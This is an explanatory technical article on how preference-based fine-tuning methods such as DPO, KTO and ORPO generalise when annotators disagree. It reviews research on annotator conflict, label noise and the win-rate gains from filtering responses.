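# How preference-based fine-tuning generalises when human preferences conflict

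## Comparison data and the two ways of training on them

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By then the model can already continue text fluently, and its developers have usually trained it on examples of good answers. This stage trains it to favour the answers people would rather receive. Developers show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to fit thousands of such choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that judging answers is often easier than writing a good one.

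Developers can use people's choices between pairs of responses in two broad ways. They can train the model to imitate the chosen responses and discard the rest, or they can train on both responses in each pair, so that the model shifts towards the chosen one relative to the other. People do not always agree about which response is better, and the same person may choose differently on different days. A choice that reflects a settled taste looks the same in the data as an accidental one. How the model behaves on new requests depends on both the training method and the source of the disagreement.

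### From a choice to a training record

An annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Explain gradient descent in two sentences" (gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting a model in small steps that reduce its error). Response A is correct and two sentences long. Response B is also correct, but it runs to a page and includes a derivation. The annotator picks A. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, uses a similar example to explain that a preference label means A is better than B under the criteria the annotator applied. It doesn't mean that A is the only good answer or that B is a bad one. If A is also friendlier and better formatted, the label doesn't show which difference led the annotator to pick it.

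The result is a comparison pair, which consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the textbook procedure, both responses come from the model about to be trained, but teams often reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that the developer chooses the prompts and the sources of the two responses but cannot choose the labels, which depend on who judges the responses.

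When several people judge the same pair, the natural summary is the share who chose A, but training data rarely includes it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets at the time either used one rater per pair or released only the aggregated label. A majority label doesn't distinguish a pair that split ten annotators six to four from one on which all ten agreed.

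### Training on the preferred response alone

For any prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and these probabilities sum to one. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Generating a response means sampling from this distribution over responses.

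Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts with target responses and adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the targets more probable. Preferred-only training is supervised fine-tuning with the preferred responses as targets. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preferred-only}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

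The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset. The logarithm is zero when the model gives the preferred response probability one and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty for giving the preferred response a low probability. The rejected response $y_l$ does not appear in the formula. Its probability can still change, because A and B share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but no term specifically lowers it. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) describe this in *ORPO* as having no mechanism for penalising rejected responses.

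Preferred-only training can be a first step before paired training as well as an alternative to it. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this first step when the model that produced the responses is unavailable, so many models that undergo paired training have already had preferred-only training on the same data.

### Training on both responses

Paired methods need some account of how a choice between two responses relates to their quality. Most borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the scores:

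$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The assumption is stronger than it looks because it determines the strength of preferences nobody has measured. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, and the assumption then implies that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778.

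The older way of using these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A separate network called the reward model learns the scores from the comparison pairs. The language model then generates responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

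Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from a known fact about the RLHF objective: for any given scores, the best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and the whole rescaled to sum to one. Write $u(y)$ for the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of a response, that is, its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the best model, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of this factor:

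$$r(x, y) = \beta \log u(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences of scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta \log u(y_w) - \beta \log u(y_l)$$

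The reward margin $z$ is $\beta$ times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts this margin into the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that an annotator would choose $y_w$. The outer logarithm penalises the model being trained when that probability is low.

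Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the implied probability is 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The ratio between them grows fourfold, and the logarithm of four is about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is therefore 0.139 and the implied probability is only 53%. To reach 70%, the ratio would have to grow about 4,800-fold. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would only have to grow 5.4-fold, which is why a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference. Even a 4,800-fold increase requires only a small change per token, since raising the probability of each token in a 200-token response by about 4% would be enough.

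In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote several close relatives of DPO as one formula, $\mathbb{E}[f(z)]$, where $z$ is the reward margin and only the function $f$ differs between methods.

| Method | $f(z)$ | Effect on a pair as its margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(z)$ | keeps pushing the margin up, ever more weakly |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | $(z - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ | pushes up to ½, then pulls back |
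| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\, 1 - z)$ | pushes up to 1, then stops |

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write IPO with the target ½, which matches the original derivation; Tang and colleagues write it with the target 1. The discrepancy is harmless, because doubling $\beta$ converts one form into the other. With SLiC the tidy picture hides more. The version that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied to human choices has no reference model inside the hinge, and it adds a likelihood term on a target response:

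$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The setting $\delta$ is the margin by which the preferred response must lead, and $\lambda$ weights the likelihood term, which keeps the model near its starting point. An experiment on "SLiC" may use either version.

### Methods between the two families

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, uses rejected responses but does not need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each training record is a single response with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". Write $r_\theta$ for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the amount by which training has raised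 that response. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates the model's overall drift from the reference model, so the probability of a desirable response has to rise by more than this drift before the loss falls much. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable labels count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. To run KTO on comparison data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split every pair in two, marking the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They call this assumption naive, and it changes the label's meaning. Response B, a correct page on gradient descent, is marked undesirable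 because it lost to A, although no annotator called it undesirable.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) approaches the middle from the other side. Hong and colleagues keep the preferred-only loss and add a paired term to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

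$P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so a long response does not count as improbable merely for being long. If this mean is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the odds are 1 and about 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the paired term is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51. There is no reference model. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, which leaves most of the weight on imitating the preferred response.

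### Two meanings of "generalises"

Researchers who report that a preference-trained model generalises may mean either of two things. One is margin accuracy, the share of unseen comparison pairs on which the reward margin is positive. Im and Li's theory concerns its complement, the share of new pairs on which the margin is zero or negative. Margin accuracy takes little compute to measure, since the responses and labels already exist and the model only has to assign probabilities to the responses.

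A related measure, ranking accuracy, leaves out the reference model and depends only on whether the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Suppose A is the preferred response, but B is four times as likely as A under the reference model. If training reduces this to twice as likely, the margin is positive but the ranking is still wrong. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practical because users receive responses drawn from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model.

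The other meaning is win rate, which is how often people, or a model used in their place, prefer the trained model's own responses to those of a fixed opponent. It is the average of $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ over prompts $x$, responses $y$ from the trained model and responses $y'$ from the opponent. The opponent varies by paper. *MixDPO* (2026) uses the model after supervised fine-tuning, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while Zhao and colleagues used reference summaries. Chen and colleagues call human win rate the gold standard but warn that it is expensive and depends on the pool of workers. *AMaPO* (2025) treats win rate as the final goal but tracks training with ranking accuracy because of win rate's cost.

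A small invented example shows how far margin accuracy and win rate can diverge. Suppose the gradient descent prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. C is incorrect, and everyone prefers A to B and B to C. We measure margin accuracy on the unseen pair of A and B, and win rate against the reference model, counting identical responses as half a win.

| | Reference model | Model P | Model Q |
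|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (short, correct) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Probability of B (long, correct) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Probability of C (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Reward margin of A over B | 0 | positive | negative |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 16.5% | 53.7% |

Model P has cut A to a third of its former probability and B to a sixth, so its margin is positive and its margin accuracy on this pair is perfect, but it gives the wrong answer four times in five. Model Q fails the margin test because B has gained proportionally a little more than A, but people would choose its answers over the reference model's more often than not. The reward margin depends only on the two responses in the pair and does not measure where the rest of the probability has gone. Zhang and Ranganath argue that an evaluation should weight each response by how often the model produces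 it, which accuracy on fixed pairs does not do.

Disagreement complicates both measures. If 60% of annotators prefer A and each unseen label comes from one of them at random, no model can expect to match more than 60% of the labels on that pair. A win rate depends on who the judges are. An answer that wins 60% of the time with a mixed panel could lose every time with a panel drawn only from the minority.

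### Conflict, label noise and cycles

Suppose the prompt is only "Explain gradient descent", without the two-sentence limit. Six of ten annotators are newcomers who want the short answer, and four are mathematics students who want the derivation. Each would make the same choice if asked again a month later. Conflict is stable disagreement like this between people about which response is better. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced IPO, builds conflict into its definition of the probability that A beats B. That probability is an average over people, and the randomness lies in which person is asked.

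Label noise occurs when a label doesn't match the annotator's preference. For example, a newcomer who prefers the short answer might click on the long one by mistake, or guess when tired. Im and Li model this noise in two ways. In the first, each correct label flips with a fixed probability $\epsilon$. In the second, annotators are unsure, and a wrong label is most likely when the two responses are close in quality. Both models assume that each comparison has a correct label, but when people's preferences conflict, no single label is correct for everyone.

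A six-to-four split may reflect different preferences or labelling errors. Four annotators in ten may want the derivation, or all ten may want the short answer while 40% of the labels are wrong. With one label per pair, the data look the same in both cases. Asking the same annotators again would help distinguish them, because people are less likely to repeat an accidental error than a settled preference. However, a consistent misreading of the instructions would still look like a preference.

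Cyclic preferences are a different problem because no single ranking fits them. Let C now be a correct explanation that uses a worked numerical example. Suppose three annotators rank the responses from best to worst as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each annotator is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce this cycle. Scores fitted to the first two majorities would predict an 80% preference for A over C, but the actual figure is 33%. This cycle comes from conflict between annotators, but noise can also produce one. If everyone ranks the responses A-B-C and the dataset holds one label for each of the three pairs, a single mistaken choice of C over A creates a cycle.

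Responses can still be scored by average preference when preferences form a cycle. A response's average preference is the chance that it beats a random draw from the model that supplied the responses. If that model produces A, B and C equally often, each has an average preference of exactly one half, so the three tie. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used this score instead of the Bradley–Terry score when they derived IPO.

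## How often annotators disagree and why

Most public datasets kept only one label per pair, which hid any disagreement between annotators, and papers rarely reported it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement statistics in most of their methods sections. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgements behind the combined labels in two existing datasets, with help from the datasets' creators.

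MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, saying which response was better or calling a tie, and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference between the scores. For both datasets, they counted a pair as divided when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's original release had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

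These rates don't measure how much of the disagreement comes from conflicting preferences. Suppose four annotators share the same preference on every pair, but each independently picks the wrong response one time in ten. They would still disagree on about 34% of pairs.

### Ten sources of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. To check that they applied the scheme consistently, three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they agreed moderately (kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

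| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The responses take the prompt in different, valid ways | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
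| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). The model describes itself as a server in one response and shows a command prompt in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and differing interpretations influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement is therefore not annotator error.

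That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers inferred causes from the text of the responses and did not ask the annotators again. If someone who prefers short answers clicked on the 356-word response by accident, the pair would be classified under verbosity. The "errors" row doesn't capture such slips either, since it covers faults in the responses that some annotators missed or minded less than others. The taxonomy does show that most divided pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about.

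### Reward models and automated judges pick a side

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model would ideally give both similar scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B on majority labels, then measured the probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher in unseen pairs. On MultiPref, this probability averaged 79% for pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice and 80% for pairs where annotators were divided. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%.

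Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the models less confident both on pairs that divided annotators and on other pairs. The MultiPref averages fell to 67% and 66%. A small gap between the two scores also did not help identify divided pairs. Given one divided pair and one other, choosing the pair with the smaller gap would have picked the divided one slightly less than half the time.

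In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues make the same complaint about DPO and similar methods, which typically treat pairs with high disagreement like unanimous ones.

The problem extends to win rates when a language model is the judge. On MultiPref, an automated judge named a winner on 74% of divided pairs and 73% of high-agreement ones, though on HelpSteer2 it did so less often on divided pairs (57% against 65%). Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge favoured compliance every time. In six others, a model asked the user what they meant, and that response lost five times. A developer who trains a model to ask for clarification, or to refuse when some users would want it to, therefore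 gets a lower win rate.

### The same annotators asked twice

Repeated judgements from the same person are better evidence about noise, and Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) collected some for *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 response pairs from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each pair twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they compared the two directly, with "no preference" allowed. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

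In the comparison format, two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. A single annotator's answers in the two formats matched on 60%. Some mismatches were outright reversals, where one answer favoured A and the other B. Two annotators contradicted each other in this way on 19% of pairs, and a single annotator contradicted their own earlier choice on 12%, almost two-thirds as often.

Some of this may come from the change of format rather than carelessness. Dsouza and Kovatchev think the two formats measure related but different things, and *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had earlier reported an "inconsistency problem" between ratings and rankings. Either explanation is a problem for a developer who treats a recorded choice as a settled preference.

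Dsouza and Kovatchev mainly wanted to separate the effects of the item, the annotator and the task. Inherently ambiguous pairs should divide people in either format. They called an item ambiguous when two annotators' scores differed by at least three points, and the ambiguous sets from the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. Disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of 0.2 with disagreement on it in the other. They also used language models to label the pairs, based on the probability each model assigned to each response. The models mostly agreed closely with one another, and the items that divided them had less than 7% overlap with those that divided people. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone and that disagreement depends largely on the task and on who does it.

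The 25% figure probably exaggerates the effect of format. A strict annotator and a generous one can score a response three points apart and still agree about which of two responses is better, so the two measures of ambiguity would differ even if each annotator's judgments were consistent. The finding is still evidence against the idea that all disagreement is stable conflict. The same two people judged each pair both times, so a settled difference in taste between them should usually have appeared both times.

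### Unstable ratings and what a filter removes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and ask whether some annotators have a preference to record. They draw on survey research since the 1960s in which people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Their own evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale, not comparisons between two responses, so an annotator's ratings can change without changing which response they would choose.

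Some annotators give the same exchange very different ratings when they see it again. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, one annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's rating of an identical exchange had changed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion and 14 to the annotator forming a judgement on the spot. They chose only cases in which the rating had changed, so these counts don't measure how common such ratings are.

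The researchers compared each annotator's scores on similar prompts to measure how often they differed. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of these comparisons differed by 15 points or more. The PRISM figure is less certain, at 20% in the main analysis but 55% in an appendix that used far more comparisons. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

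Then they tested what happens when inconsistent annotators are left out. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the same annotator's ratings}}$$

and split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated votes by five annotators per prompt, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful", filtering flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, according to the paper's headline figure. The appendix gives counts: 17 prompts flipped when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did.

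The result shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal when only five vote. It is weaker evidence that filtering removes noise, because the ratio is calculated without asking anyone the same question twice. For example, one annotator might find every privacy prompt seriously harmful and rate each near 90, while another rates idle curiosity at 10 and stalking at 90. The second will tend to have the higher ratio, even if neither annotator's views change over the next month. Filtering on this ratio could therefore remove people who draw finer distinctions within a theme, which would explain the higher average harm rating among those who remain. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

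### Where the HH-RLHF noise figure comes from

Papers on label noise often repeat the claim that 25 to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are wrong. Im and Li, for example, refer to "more than 25% of noise". The range seems to combine two quite different measurements.

The 25% figure comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024). They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF's labels, shuffling the order of the data each time, and averaged the ten score differences for every training pair. For about 25% of pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on the whole favoured the response the annotator had rejected. Wang and colleagues wrote that these pairs "may have incorrect preference labels".

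GPT-4 relabelled a validation set, and its choices matched the original labels on 96% of the 500 pairs the reward models were surest about but only 16% of the 500 lowest-scoring pairs. Reward models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth of the training data did better on the validation set when the labels on those pairs were reversed.

Both results show that the suspect labels go against the common pattern, but a minority's honest preferences would too, so the method cannot distinguish errors from disagreement. If three-quarters of annotators liked brief answers, one-quarter liked thorough ones, and nobody ever made a mistake, all ten reward models trained on one label per pair would learn to favour brevity and would score a quarter of the labels as negative. GPT-4 would reject the same labels if it also favoured brevity. Reversing them would still improve accuracy on the validation set, since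 most labels there also come from the majority.

Figures near 30% come from another source, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which states that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. Its table of earlier results lists 27.9 to 30% for Anthropic's data, but that entry is for preferences supplied by an AI labeller and is not an error rate for the human labels in HH-RLHF.

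The only figure from human annotators is Anthropic's report, quoted by Wang and colleagues, that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. This figure is equally consistent with annotator error and with differences of opinion. If every pair had one correct answer and both groups erred independently at the same rate, an error rate of about 24.5% would produce 63% agreement. If nobody erred and opinion on every pair split 75.5 to 24.5, two people chosen at random would also agree 63% of the time.

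Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had people re-annotate a subset of HH-RLHF with "both are good" and "both are bad" as added options. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, the researchers attributed 37% of cases to different thresholds, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to plain mislabelling. The 2% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because new annotators would agree about an obvious mistake, so most such mistakes would fall outside this group. Where the new annotators agreed that both responses were bad, the main problems were harmful advice (39%) and misinformation or irrelevance (36%). The original annotators had to choose one of the two anyway, and the label doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

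### What one label or a majority vote loses

The way labels are collected affects how much disagreement a preference dataset records. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short explanation of gradient descent and 40% prefer a long one. If one random person labels each of many similar pairs, about 60% of the labels will favour the short answer, so the dataset preserves the overall split even though no individual pair shows it. If five people vote on each pair and only the winner is stored, the short answer wins 68% of the time, and with a very large panel it would win almost always. Majority voting reduces accidental errors, but it also under-represents the minority's preference.

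Disagreement between annotators matters most when a prompt has several good answers, which is common. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, sampled 150 pairs of responses from six datasets, and their three annotators judged that 106 of the pairs had prompts with more than one correct answer. The annotators also estimated how many people in ten would prefer each response. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.80 when there was one correct answer and 0.57 when there were several. When there were several and the prompts came from datasets the model had not trained on, the correlation was only 0.25. The estimates are three people's guesses about a population rather than poll results, and some of the groups are small.

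Other information is lost too: how strongly the annotator felt, whether they would have called a tie, and who they were. Without annotators' identities, single comparisons cannot reveal groups with different tastes. A vote from several people also doesn't replace asking the same person again. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item annotation job would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeated items would expose annotators who answer at random, but not those who consistently misread the instructions.

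## What a model learns from preferred responses alone

Rejected responses still affect preferred-only training indirectly, because a response becomes a training target only if it was preferred to one of them. If both responses in each pair come from the same model, we can use a short calculation to work out what the trained model should produce.

### The target distribution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference model, and a randomly chosen person labels each pair. In symbols, the average preference of a response $y$ is

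$$a(y) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, P(y \succ y')$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. When the two samples are identical, each counts as winning half the time.

A response $y$ can become the preferred response in two ways. It can be the first sample and beat the second, or it can be the second and beat the first. In both cases the model has to produce $y$, which happens with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and $y$ has to beat a random sample from the same model, which happens with probability $a(y)$. Adding the two cases gives the distribution of preferred responses:

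$$p^*(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)$$

These probabilities sum to one because two samples from the same model are equally likely to win. The average of $a(y)$ over the model's responses is therefore ½, and multiplying by the factor of 2 gives one.

Averaged over many pairs, the preferred-only loss equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The KL term is zero only when the trained model's distribution matches $p^*$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training therefore multiplies the original probability of each response by twice its average preference. Real training only approximates this, partly because many datasets have one pair per prompt. The model is then trained on a single draw from $p^*$ for each prompt and has to infer the rest of the distribution from similar prompts. If training continues too long, the model may memorise that draw.

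The derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so it also covers cyclic preferences. In the earlier three-way cycle, where the responses tied on average preference, every multiplier is 1, so the target is the original model.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived a version of this target for a different situation. They were interested in image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request and lets the user pick one. The picked images end up in public datasets and then in the training data of later models. If a user picks from $K$ candidates according to Bradley–Terry scores $r$ (extended from two options to $K$), a model trained on the picks multiplies the probability of each output by

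$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

where the $y_i$ are the other candidates. With $K = 2$, this is twice the average preference. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the multiplier is always below $K$, which stops the model from concentrating too heavily on high-scoring outputs.

With pairs, one round of preferred-only training can at most double a response's probability, but it can remove almost all of it. Suppose the model gives a brilliant answer 1% of the time and everyone prefers it to anything else. After training, the model gives it about 2% of the time. Now suppose the model gives a wrong answer 2% of the time and everyone prefers any correct answer. A wrong answer becomes a training target only when both samples are wrong, so its probability falls to 0.04%. When people agree, one round is therefore much better at removing rare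 mistakes than at making rare good answers more common.

### The gain from one round

The win rate of the target distribution over the original model is the average of $a(y)$ over responses from $p^*$:

$$\sum_y p^*(y)\,a(y) \;=\; 2\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)^2 \;=\; 2\left(\tfrac14 + \mathrm{Var}[a]\right) \;=\; \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}[a]$$

The middle step holds because the mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, and the mean here is ½. Zhang and Ranganath prove this result for any pattern of preferences. With many prompts, the variance is the average of the variances within each prompt, so it doesn't matter that the model answers some prompts better than others.

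The gain comes entirely from differences in how well people like the model's responses to the same prompt. A model that always gives equally popular answers gains nothing, even if the answers are worded differently. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend increasing the diversity of responses for this kind of training, but the diversity is useful only if it includes better answers. A developer could also increase the variance in popularity by sampling from a version of the model that often produces nonsense. The trained model would easily beat that version, but the formula wouldn't guarantee any improvement over the version users normally see.

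The variance is at most 1/12. It is highest when everyone shares one ranking and the model has so many possible responses that two samples are almost never the same, because the average preferences are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The win rate in this case can be found by drawing three responses from the original model, two for the annotator to choose between and one as the opponent. The annotator's choice stands for the trained model's response, so the trained model wins if the best of the three is in the annotator's pair. Each response is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is two-thirds. Conflict, label noise and cycles can only reduce the variance.

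Training can be effective even when the win rate is low. In the example with 2% wrong answers, training removes nearly all the errors, but the win rate is only 51% because the original model was already right 98% of the time and equally good answers split their contests evenly.

### Stricter filters

Choosing the better of two responses is a mild filter. A developer could filter more strongly by sampling $n$ responses to each prompt and keeping only the best, which is called best-of-$n$. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-$n$ beats the original model $n/(n+1)$ of the time if there is a single ranking and no ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this win rate is an upper bound when ties are possible. They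 also analysed a threshold filter, which keeps sampling until a response reaches a set score. If a share $w$ of the model's responses reaches that score, the filter's win rate is $1 - w/2$.

The table applies these formulas to a model with a very large number of possible responses and one ranking that everyone shares.

| Responses used as targets | Win rate over the original | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
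| Better of two | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| Top half | 75.0% | 0.69 |
| Best of four | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| Best of sixteen | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| Top tenth | 95.0% | 2.30 |

Best-of-four has a higher win rate than the top-half filter and drifts slightly less. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ comes very close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence. Ordinary preferred-only training is the case $n = 2$, so it is efficient in this sense, but it changes the model only a little. It has no equivalent of DPO's $\beta$ that would make the change larger, so the developer has to change the data instead.

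Zhang and Ranganath extend their own theorem to stricter filters. The general relationship is easy to derive. If the filter keeps response $y$ with probability $k(y)$, the win rate over the original model is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[k, a]}{\mathbb{E}[k]}$$

where the covariance and the mean are over the original model's responses. Choosing from pairs corresponds to $k = a$, which gives back the earlier formula. A stricter filter gains more if it discards more responses and the ones it keeps are those people like. Its gain still depends on differences in average preference, because the covariance is zero when all the responses are equally popular.

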